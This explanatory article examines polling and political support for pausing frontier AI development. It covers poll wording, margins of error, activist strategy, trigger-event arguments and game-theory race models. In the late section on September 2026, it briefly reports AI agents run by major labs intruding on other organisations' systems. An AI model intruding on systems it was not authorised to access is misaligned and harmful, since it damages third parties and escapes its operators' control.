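# Public and political support for pausing AI development: how fast it shifts and whether a shift in one country says anything about another

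## What a pause would be and how support for it is measured

A pause in AI development is a proposed halt to building AI systems above some level of capability, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met. The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do most of that work. Since 2023, pollsters have often found majorities willing to slow or pause AI development, but no major government has ordered a pause. People who follow the subject disagree about how solid that support is, how fast it could grow, and whether a shift in one country is a reason to expect one in a country with different politics.

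*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. On 22 October 2025, the institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Bloomberg covered it that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). On 12 September 2026, within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

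### Four proposals that sound alike

Those calls ask for different things, and polls often blur them.

The best-known request for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, is narrower than its reputation suggests. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) limits the halt to training models larger than GPT-4. Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue. The FAQ suggests defining "more powerful" by a threshold on the total computation used in a training run, which most researchers at the time treated as a fair proxy for capability. Labs and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop on their own. It also required the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, gave no method for verifying it.

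Even people who want a pause have meant several things by the word. *Pause For Thought*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous. Some wanted a "surgical" pause, timed for just before AI becomes dangerous and lasting only as long as the leading country's head start. Others wanted a "regulatory" pause, which would end once a licensing agency was in place, and some wanted a total stop. Nobody would defend a simple six-month pause, although many of them had signed the letter calling for one. One objection was that chips would keep improving during the halt, so progress would jump when it resumed. Another was that the most careful companies would obey and lose ground to the rest. One participant, David Manheim, thought afterwards that many opponents had been arguing against something the supporters were not proposing.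 If specialists can misunderstand each other like this, a survey respondent who gets one line about a "pause" could have any of these versions in mind.

A slowdown is continued development at a deliberately lower pace. People can favour it as an alternative to a pause or as the next step after one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". To him, it means that companies take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they have. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" while again arguing for slowing down. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) for pausing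 research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown.

A ban is a prohibition with no planned end. Campaigners usually propose one for superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The 2025 statement doesn't quite fit this definition, because it names two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, as saying "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement sets no time limit and targets a kind of system that nobody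 has yet built, so a respondent could support it and still want next year's models released on schedule.

Ordinary safety regulation governs how companies test their systems, what they disclose and who pays for harm. It need not limit the pace of development. The 2023 letter listed such measures separately, as work to do in parallel with the pause: new regulators, audits, watermarks on AI output, and liability. However, a single bill can combine regulation with a slowdown. Of the five elements in Amodei's November outline for legislation, risk assessments, testing with audits, and evaluators embedded in the companies are regulation. The other two, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors and a general pacing of the frontier, are a slowdown.

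The categories are easily confused, as in the press release for the 2025 statement. In the institute's American poll, 73% supported robust regulation, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure seems to include everyone who did not support the status quo. If so, it combines people who want a prohibition with people who want only safety rules, and possibly with people who have no view.

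### What a poll question can pick up

Small changes in a question's wording can change the answers a lot. Pew Research Center's *Questionnaire design* (2020) gives an example from January 2003, when 68% of Americans favoured military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% did. Both figures are valid, but the second measures support for military action given its possible casualties. A question about pausing AI can likewise mention human extinction, lost medical advances, China, or none of these, and no neutral wording settles what people "really" think.

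Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, cites a British survey in which 43% thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks and 14% saw more benefits. Pessimists outnumbered optimists two to one, but reporting only those two groups would leave out the largest one.

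"Don't know" answers cause a similar difficulty, because their number depends partly on how the pollster asks. Pew Research Center reports that when a survey does not offer the option, people on the telephone are more likely to volunteer it than people online are to skip the question. Moving a poll from telephone to online can therefore lower the recorded number of undecided people and raise both recorded support and recorded opposition, even if nobody has changed their mind. The effect could be large on a subject that many respondents have hardly considered.

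The usual remedy is a trend question, which the same pollster repeats in the same words so that the answers can be compared over time. Trend questions about AI are scarce. In January 2025 Dreksler and colleagues knew of no long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI, though Germany had a monthly survey of 1,000 people between 2020 and 2024. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) uses two American series that the pollster YouGov updates twice a year, but neither is about a pause. In one, workers say whether they fear automation of their jobs, and in the other, respondents say whether they think robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

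Pollsters can repeat a question in two ways. A repeated cross-section draws a new sample from the same population each round, while a panel returns to the same people, though Pew Research Center notes that panels lose some members and recruit others over time. A cross-section shows only the net change. If a tenth of the public starts supporting a pause while another tenth stops, the total stays flat, and only a panel would show that a fifth of the public had switched. This matters because a steady majority is less solid if the people in it keep changing. However, panel members who answer questions about AI every few months may start to pay more attention to it than other people do.

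Comparing one pollster's figure with another's is riskier still. A house effect is a lasting difference between pollsters' results that comes from their methods rather than from public opinion. It can arise from how a firm recruits and weights respondents, or whether it pushes the undecided to choose. Firms also change their methods, and Pew Research Center found that 61% of the American polling organisations that published national surveys in both 2016 and 2022 had done so in between. Many newer pollsters rely on cheap opt-in samples of people who volunteer for online surveys, and such samples are the norm in research on AI. Of the 112 studies that Dreksler and colleagues could classify, 18% used probability samples, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, and 43% recruited people online without quotas or adjustments.

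Errors of this kind are substantial. Gigafact's *Do most election polls have a higher margin of error* cites a study of 4,221 late-campaign polls whose real margin of error was 6 to 7 points, about double the 3 that pollsters usually report. Trend questions, which a firm repeats over time, avoid part of this error. If a firm's method overstates support for a pause by 4 points every time, the overstatement doesn't affect the difference between its results.

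### How big a change has to be

Chance remains. Two polls of the same public will differ a little even if no one's opinion has moved, because each reaches different people. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares supporting a pause in the two polls, written as proportions, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of respondents. For independent random samples, the standard error of the change is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

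and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error. Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, explains the reasoning: each poll has its own sampling variance, and for independent samples the variances add. When the two polls have equal margins, the margin on the change is therefore about 1.41 times as large as either (the square root of 2). It is not the same as one poll's margin, which is the number that news reports normally print, and it is not double that number either.

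In two invented polls of 1,000 people each, support for a pause is 36% in the first and 39% in the second. The two terms under the root are 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,000 and 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,000, which sum to about 0.00047. The square root is about 0.0216, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.042, or 4.2 points. The estimated change is 3 points, plus or minus 4.2. Support may have risen by as much as 7 points or fallen by 1, so the measured rise could be chance. Bringing the margin down to 3 points would take about 2,000 respondents in each poll. In a real example from Franklin, approval of President George W. Bush fell from 36% to 32% between two polls of about 1,000 adults in early 2007. The margin was 4.15 points, so the drop was not quite significant.

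Net support, the share in favour minus the share against, is noisier than either share alone. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives an example from election polling. If each poll has a margin of error of 3 points on a single candidate's support, the margin on a change in the lead between two polls is about 8 points. Subgroups are also noisier because they contain fewer people. A group of 160 within a national sample has a margin of about 8 points on one percentage from one poll, and the margin on a change between polls is larger. A claim that support has jumped among young people or one party's voters therefore needs a large sample of that group.

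The formula also assumes a simple random sample, which almost no pollster has. Some people are harder to reach than others, so pollsters give more weight to answers from under-represented groups. Weighting makes the sample more like the population, but it also makes the result depend more on fewer people, which increases its variance. Statisticians call this increase the design effect. Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, estimates it by dividing the weights' standard deviation by their mean, squaring the result and adding 1. A poll of 1,000 people with a design effect of 1.5 has an effective sample of 667, and its margin grows from 3.1 points to 3.8. In the invented example, the same design effect in both polls would widen the margin on the change from 4.2 points to about 5.2. Langer Research adds that many published polls leave out the design effect, and that the calculation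 requires a probability sample. The margin printed with an opt-in poll is therefore a rough guide at best.

A panel can detect smaller changes than the formula suggests. The same people tend to give similar answers twice, so much of the chance error in the first round recurs in the second and cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. If the pollster had interviewed the same 1,000 people both times, and their two answers had a correlation of 0.6, the unweighted margin of error would shrink to about 2.7 points and the 3-point rise would exceed it.

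More often, it helps to have more polls. According to Pew Research Center, two polls are almost never enough to reliably measure a change in an election race, but a series of polls moving in the same direction can be good evidence of one, even when each change is within the margin of error. A single dramatic result can be weak evidence even when it falls outside the margin. Of the 590 national polls on the 2012 presidential contest, about 30 would have fallen outside their margins by chance alone.

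### Public support, political support and salience

All of this concerns public support, meaning what people answer when a pollster raises the subject. Political support is backing from people who can enact a restriction, or from voters who will reward them for doing so. Public support can exist without political support. A legislator may read that most constituents would accept a pause and still see nothing to gain from proposing one, if none of them will base their vote on it and an affected industry will spend money against it. Legislators can respond more to a small group that votes on the issue than to a large one that does not.

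Public and political support are connected by salience, the weight an issue has with people when nobody has prompted them, above all when they vote. A question about pausing AI cannot measure salience, because it prompts people to think about AI. Pollsters get closer by asking an open question, such as what the most important problem facing the country is, and counting how many people mention AI. They can also ask which issues will decide a person's vote, though a list that includes AI is also a prompt. Dreksler and colleagues warn that a person's attitude to AI is no clear sign of how that person will act politically. The surveys they reviewed were poorly suited to testing this, because 88% of the questions dealt with knowledge and beliefs and 7% with behaviour.

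## The view that a majority already wants a pause

Many campaigners think that most people already want AI development paused or tightly restricted, and that the main work left is to turn this public support into political support. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a report on the institute's own survey, concludes that there is "a clear mandate for policymakers and industry leaders" to advance cautiously. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from the consumer group Public Citizen, tells lawmakers who side with the industry that they are "on the wrong side of public opinion". The web page introducing the memo, *Big Tech Keeps Selling AI. The Public Still Isn't Buying It*, argues that AI companies still have to change people's minds, and that their heavy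 spending on lobbying has not done so.

Much of Public Citizen's evidence concerns regulation or a slowdown rather than a pause, though. The memo opens by claiming that voters in both parties overwhelmingly oppose AI's development, but the polls it lists found milder views. In a Gallup survey from September 2025, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. In an Ipsos poll from March 2026, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, while 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. The only poll in the memo with a question about a pause is the Future of Life Institute's.

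### The polls that asked about a pause

The first large poll came on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the open letter. YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause of at least six months, citing fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Respondents then said whether they were for or against "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Of the whole sample, 69% supported the pause (41% strongly, 28% somewhat), 13% opposed it (4% strongly, 9% somewhat) and 18% were not sure.

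Verasight, another polling firm, asked 1,509 adults a different question between 30 July and 4 August 2025. The question didn't mention the letter, but it said "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that does better than people at most tasks. The pause would last until there were stronger rules. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% favoured the pause (36% strongly and 31% somewhat), 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. The title's "more powerful AI systems" is a broader category than the one in the question.

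The Future of Life Institute's figure comes from a survey of 2,000 adults that the firm Bryson Gillette carried out between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. They were given much more to read than respondents in the other polls. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) shows that they first saw descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI, and rated the benefits and risks of each as reasons for or against developing it. In one description, they read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take only months or even weeks.

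The pause was also one item in a list of approaches, and people could support as many as they liked. Slow, heavily regulated development got 73% and an immediate halt got 64%, so at least 37% of adults must have backed both. Some of them may have meant one after the other, but that less easily explains the answers of people who work in AI and machine learning. Heavily regulated development was their most popular option, yet 52% of them also supported unrestricted development. "Support" in this survey seems to mean finding an option acceptable, not necessarily preferring it. When pollsters make people choose, a halt does less well. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, likely voters preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and the headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) was that Americans want to slow AI development but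 not stop it.

The institute's survey also produced a second 64% figure, which is easy to mistake for the first. The second figure accompanied the *Statement on Superintelligence* and concerns whether anyone should develop superhuman AI at all. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of adults said nobody should ever develop it, and 34% said developers should go ahead only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe. A ban with no planned end therefore had 30% support, less than half the headline figure.

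In September 2026, the progressive firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set safety rules, and would also permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

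### Whether the majority has been there all along

These polls put support at 69%, 67%, 64% and 68% over almost three and a half years. Worry about AI grew over the same period, and Quinnipiac University (2026) found views still growing more negative between April 2025 and March 2026. If worry made people want a pause, support should have grown with it. Support was already near two-thirds before most of the rise in worry, which suggests a long-standing preference. Many people may simply favor caution with a powerful new technology and say so whenever a pollster asks.

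A lasting disposition to favour a pause would help campaigners because it would probably outlive any particular news story. But it would also mean that two-thirds of the public had favoured a pause since 2023 without any major government ordering one. More support of the same kind might then achieve little, which is why these campaigners emphasise organisation. Few people were thinking about AI when the first polls came out. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of about 28 surveys, noted that fewer than 1% of Americans considered it the most important political issue.

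However, the four figures come from four different questions. YouGov asked about a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI, Verasight about a pause of unknown length on systems that outperform humans, and Bryson Gillette about an immediate stop until someone proves AI safe. The later proposals demand more, which should lower support, but they also concern more frightening systems, which should raise it. The totals don't show how far these effects cancel out, so underlying support could have grown a good deal or shrunk between 2023 and 2025 even though the figures stayed flat. The firms also recruit their respondents differently, which adds to the uncertainty.

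The steady two-thirds may also have less to do with AI than with how people answer surveys. Three of the questions describe a cautious-sounding proposal without giving the case against it, and two of those mention support from experts or technology leaders. Many people with no settled opinion might agree to that. In January 2024 Verasight gave respondents an argument for speeding up AI development and another for slowing it down. *More Americans want to slow AI development than speed it up* reports that 47% sided with slowing, 24% with speeding up and 29% with neither. The 47% is 20 points below Verasight's result for a pause a year and a half later, but both the question and the date had changed, so the gap is weak evidence about whether opinion moved.

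The starting point is shakier than it looks, even with the wording held fixed. Between 7 and 11 April 2023, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens and randomly gave them one of three versions of the pause question. One was the original, word for word. This time YouGov found 61% in support and 19% opposed, 8 points less support than the week before. If about a third of the sample saw that version, the margin on the change is a little over 5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. News of the letter may have faded, or the new order of questions may have mattered. In the second poll people answered questions about human extinction before they reached the pause, which one might have expected to push support up. (More neutral wordings did worse still, with 57% in this poll and 51% in one by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.)

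By the summer of 2025, support for a pause was flat or slightly down if measured from 69%, but up 6 points if measured from 61%. The case for a standing majority depends on the first reading, which could be tested by asking the 2023 question again in the same position in a similar questionnaire. Despite the differences in wording, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by more than two to one in each of these polls, though that is a more modest claim than a standing majority.

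Several of the sponsors want AI restricted. The Future of Life Institute cites its own poll, in the headline of Hardin's press release, as proof that Americans don't want superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute also campaigns for caution, and AI Impacts warns that Data for Progress and Rethink Priorities may have agendas too. But the numbers don't fit well with the idea that advocates manufactured the majority. Verasight paid for its own survey and YouGov published its own, and their headline figures are as high as the Future of Life Institute's. The lowest support for a pause in AI Impacts' list, 49% with 25% opposed, comes from a poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov, which asked about a "legally enforced" pause. Sponsors still choose which questions to ask and which results to put in a headline, as the two figures of 64% show.

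### Elmore's case for appealing to the public

In 2023 the American activist Holly Elmore set out a strategy based on this majority. Elmore wanted an indefinite global pause on frontier models, until it was safe to proceed. The strategy was written for people who worked on AI safety, most of whom had avoided public campaigning. Elmore argued that ChatGPT had made the danger of AI a respectable subject and that polls showed the public was already receptive. In the polls Elmore cited, 51% to 61% supported a pause, a smaller majority than YouGov's 69%. The questions were also about a short pause or a pause on some research, which is much less than Elmore was proposing.

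Elmore's central idea is a division of labour between people who work within companies and governments (the "inside game") and people who put pressure on them from outside (the "outside game"). AI safety had almost no outside game. Elmore's model was the animal welfare movement, where some groups negotiate reforms with food companies while more radical ones break into farms at night and film the conditions. Companies settle with the negotiators partly because the alternative is worse. Similarly, public pressure could help organisations that test AI models for danger, which would have less reason to fear losing access to the models if companies needed their approval to calm the public. Polls, letters and protests would also give politicians something to set against the industry's lobbying.

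Elmore cites precedents including the abolition of slavery, votes for women and the prohibition of alcohol in the United States, but acknowledges that it is hard to prove what caused such changes. These campaigns all succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often campaigns fail. They also fit poorly with the idea that a majority already exists, since abolitionists and suffragists spent decades changing people's minds.

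Regulation is more popular than a pause, but Elmore thought that "Regulate AI" could mean almost anything and that "Align AI" (make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) takes too long to explain. "Pause AI" is short, and if politicians garble it, the likely result is still some delay, which Elmore would welcome. It also shifts the burden of proof, so that companies must show their systems are safe before they continue. The lack of detail did not trouble Elmore, who saw it as the campaigners' job to supply the aim and the legislators' job to write the law. A poll that leaves "pause" vague is therefore less of a problem for someone with this view than for a pollster.

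Elmore worried most about partisanship. If Donald Trump adopted the slogan, Elmore wrote, his opponents might start to favour faster development simply to oppose him. The only remedy Elmore offered was a coalition too broad for either side to claim. Others in the field fear that an aroused public could act unpredictably. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, rejects this in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). Grace thinks that involving the public is not very dangerous, and that the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little.

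Organising had begun by the autumn of 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* called for a walkout on 20 October, and its partners included Public Citizen, National Nurses United, the Women's March and the climate group Sunrise Movement. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered one of the protests. Most of the partners are progressive groups, a narrower alliance than Elmore's broad coalition. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement came closer, as it was signed by both Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

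Elmore also believed that time was short, because people would come to like using AI and become less willing to stop it. Polls so far show little sign of this. In April 2023 YouGov found that people who often used AI tools were at least as likely as other Americans to support a pause. They were also more likely to oppose one, because fewer of them were unsure. In August 2026 Just Capital (2026), a nonprofit that surveys the public about business, found 78% support among people who used AI a few times a week. Less frequent users were less likely to support a pause, no more likely to oppose it, and more likely to be unsure. Neither survey directly tests Elmore's prediction, because both compare different people at one moment rather than following the same people as AI becomes part of their lives.

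## The view that support can jump quickly, and that a jump abroad shows it

Other supporters of a pause put less weight on today's majorities and expect some sudden event to change what politicians will consider. According to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people in their own field, AI safety, mostly say that a pause isn't politically feasible. These supporters reply with an argument in four steps.

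1. Governments have adopted restrictions that looked politically impossible soon after a trigger event, meaning a sudden, widely reported event that draws attention to a danger.
2. AI is likely to produce trigger events of its own, such as mass unemployment or an AI system that damages vital infrastructure.
3. Politicians' present refusal to consider a pause is therefore a poor guide to what they would do after such an event.
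4. A swing in one country disproves the claim that such swings cannot happen, so nobody can rule one out elsewhere on that ground.

The usual examples are Germany's exit from nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, Europe's turn against genetically modified crops, the Covid lockdowns and Finland's entry into NATO. Finnish support for membership was below 30% in the late 1990s and 53% a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, according to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. The think tank CEPA thought the change had surprised Finland's political elite.

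### Possible or likely

The last step is an existence proof, an argument that something can happen because it has happened at least once. A single democracy that gave up a profitable technology out of fear refutes the claim that no democracy would. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that the United States or China wouldn't. Someone who holds the narrower view can accept every example and still point to differences with AI, such as the size of the industry or the military rivalry.

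A shift in one country supports the weaker claim that a shift in another is possible. To support the stronger claim that such a shift is likely, we would need to know how often similar events failed to produce a restriction and how much the two countries have in common. The usual examples can't show how often such events fail, because people chose them for having succeeded.

Several campaigning texts keep mostly to the weak claim. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, by the campaign group PauseAI, lists treaties in which governments gave up a technology, including the Montreal Protocol on gases that damage the ozone layer and the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. It adds that about 60 countries have fully or partly banned human cloning without a formal agreement. These cases show that restraint can spread widely, but they give little evidence of how quickly. PauseAI expects growing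 problems with AI to bring more regulation eventually, but is more cautious about predicting a pause, saying that unemployment and incidents "could put most people on the same page, either progressively or suddenly". *Go mobilize: lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* concludes with confidence that trigger events were crucial to Europe's restrictions on genetically modified crops, but lists whether AI will have such events as a key uncertainty.

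The strong claim appears in shorter, more personal pieces. *Our current big stupid*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that "we are likely to encounter a moment" when 40% of people realise that AI could take over, for example if another 1% of the population loses its jobs every month. The author thinks the United States would treat making AI chips like uranium enrichment if that many people were frightened, and that almost nobody has planned for this. The author calls the post a "lukewarm take from the gut" and offers no evidence for the forecast or the 40% figure.

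Some readers who replied to the post doubted that alarm on this scale would lead to a restriction. One expected the response to AI to become partisan, as the response to Covid soon did after starting as a broad wish to keep each other safe. Another cited a study of American policymaking in which the preferences of average citizens had a coefficient of 0.03, against 0.76 for economic elites and 0.56 for interest groups. A third pointed out that the study's model explained only 7% of the variation in which policies passed, so it is weak evidence about anyone's influence.

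*On the political feasibility of stopping AI*, from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that there is probably "a very narrow window" between a society too calm to do anything substantial and one so upset that getting rid of advanced AI chips seems moderate. It argues that people who take AI's power seriously will also worry about their jobs, about who controls the systems, and about humans becoming irrelevant. They will distrust complicated rules that only experts understand, and "stop" is simple. If this is right, the public could move almost directly from inaction to supporting a halt. The AI Policy Institute's finding that likely voters preferred safety standards to a ban is some evidence against this. Those voters may not have been alarmed yet, but if that is the explanation, nobody can test the prediction until voters are alarmed.

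Elmore's *Overton window shift amnesia* takes this view furthest, concluding that "pausing AI will very likely feel impossible until it feels inevitable". The Overton window is the range of ideas that a society treats as acceptable at a given time. Elmore theorizes that people judge themselves against the standards around them and remember having always been slightly ahead. When the standards change, people forget how firmly they and everyone else once resisted, so the next change looks impossible too. Elmore saw this happen with gay marriage and thinks it is happening with AI. In 2023, AI safety experts in Berkeley said that the issue wasn't salient and that talk of extinction was too weird for politicians. Three years later, the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney called extinction risk the country's most urgent priority.

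The theory explains why people might underestimate change, but we can't use it to predict which causes will win, since those that win and those that lose both feel impossible beforehand. Gay marriage is also an odd model for a quick jump because, by Elmore's own account, standards of that kind move over years and decades.

None of these three pieces cites a shift in one country as a reason to expect a shift in another. Their arguments rest on expectations about AI, a view of human nature, or recent American politics. The strong claim could still be true.

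### Sudden action in June, refusal in September

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used national security export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling access for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, 2026). Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline to comply* (2026) described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Elmore, writing the next day, called it "a partial pause in one swoop".

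The order paused use, though, and didn't forbid Anthropic to train a successor. Officials issued it under powers they already had, so they didn't need public opinion to shift first. The episode is good evidence that a government can act suddenly against a leading AI company, but much weaker evidence that support for a pause can jump.

Events later that year gave this view less support. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, describes several incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. Industry leaders then called for a slower pace, and the Trump administration refused. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said "We can't pause" on 8 September, on the grounds that China would not. People who believe in trigger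 events can answer that these incidents were too small. They may be right, but they need to say in advance how large an event has to be, because the theory can't be proved wrong if an event only counts as a trigger once a restriction has followed it.

### Whether self-interest could produce a pause

Bessent's reason is the standard objection to a pause, that if one country stops, its rival gets ahead. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence could still serve each country's own interests. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute.

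Their model has two states, and each either races or pauses. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system, which ruins both states. The 15% comes from the authors' reading of surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and still wins keeps control. If the winner keeps control, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1.

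Let p be a state's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and σ the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the rival pauses, it pays to pause as well when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − p) − 1

If the rival races, it pays to pause only when

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − p) − 1

For two evenly matched states (p = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with little uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If both states put the harm from losing control at less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, they race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can be confident that a sprint would succeed.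 A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers them.

The result changes when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and both put C at 2. The leader now pauses whatever the laggard does, but the laggard races because that is its only real chance of overtaking. It would not join the pause until C reached about 3.6. Two countries can therefore fear a catastrophe equally and still act differently, so a pause in one would be a poor guide to what the other will do. In the model, both could also shift together if a bad enough accident raised C in both countries at once. This would be a common shock, one event that moves several countries, and neither would need to follow the other's example.

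Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' perception of C is rising. They cite the 2023 open letter, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that November. These show concern, but not that it has grown relative to the prize. Trump's remark in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins" is close to a statement that W equals 1. Roussel and colleagues claim only that the conditions for a moratorium "may be closer than is commonly assumed".

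The model leaves out voters and treats each state as a single rational actor, though the authors acknowledge that elections can push governments towards short-term choices. Its "pause" is also closer to a very careful slowdown than to a moratorium, because when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win, slowly and with no risk.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In Tan's model, the race is already under way, and each side decides when to deploy by comparing the payoff from going first with the payoff from going second. A catastrophe would hit both sides equally, so the harm appears in both payoffs and cancels out, however large it is. Greater danger doesn't slow the race, and it widens the range of conditions in which both sides rationally deploy at an expected loss. Tan expects "warning shots", disasters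 short of extinction, to fail as a deterrent because the winner would still take everything.

The two models differ on whether one state's restraint makes everyone safer. In the evenly matched example from Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while its rival races cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, because it might still win. In Tan's model, the side that waits faces the same chance of ruin and gives up the prize. If Tan is closer to the truth, a trigger event could transform public opinion without changing governments' incentives. Tan's remedies are to make developers liable for harm and to share the winner's gains.

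### Whether a country gets only one attempt

If support can jump, campaigners have to decide whether to press for a pause now or wait. The researcher Carl Shulman argued for waiting when he explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why he hadn't signed the 2023 letter. He thought a pause would do far more good later, when AI was improving extremely fast, and that an early one, especially if voluntary, might use up the willingness to pause again. People often shorten this to the claim that society may get only one chance to pause. Shulman was more tentative, and said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers. Elmore reports that Shulman later clarified that he was objecting to unilateral pauses.

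Elmore calls the one-shot claim "asinine". On this view, a pause becomes more popular as people get used to the idea, and nobody can time a political demand precisely. A warning shot will help mainly if people have already heard of a pause and can see it as the remedy. Others who hold this view cite the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who pointed out that American presidents tend to gain influence from legislative victories rather than lose it.

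Poll totals since 2023 are hard to compare, but they have stayed roughly flat even though many more people must have come across the idea of a pause. They therefore don't clearly support Elmore's claim about familiarity. Familiarity might still have made supporters more committed or politicians less nervous, which poll totals wouldn't measure.

The sides also disagree about whether an early pause would make later ones easier. Advocates think it would put in place the mechanisms for later pauses and show a discouraged public that institutions can steer technology. Sceptics point to the Covid lockdowns, which arguably left people less willing to accept such measures again. Advocates reply that lockdowns disrupted everyone's daily life, whereas a halt to training new models would barely affect it. That seems right about the direct effects, but a pause could still cause a backlash if it let China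 catch up or had no visible benefit. One participant in the debate thought an early pause was about equally likely to help or hurt the chances of a later one.

Supporters of an early pause also disagree about how quickly a government could stop development. One took the June export order as a sign that Washington could do so quickly after a clear warning, but still wanted campaigners to start building political will immediately. Others replied that an emergency halt might come too late and that negotiations with other countries could take years.

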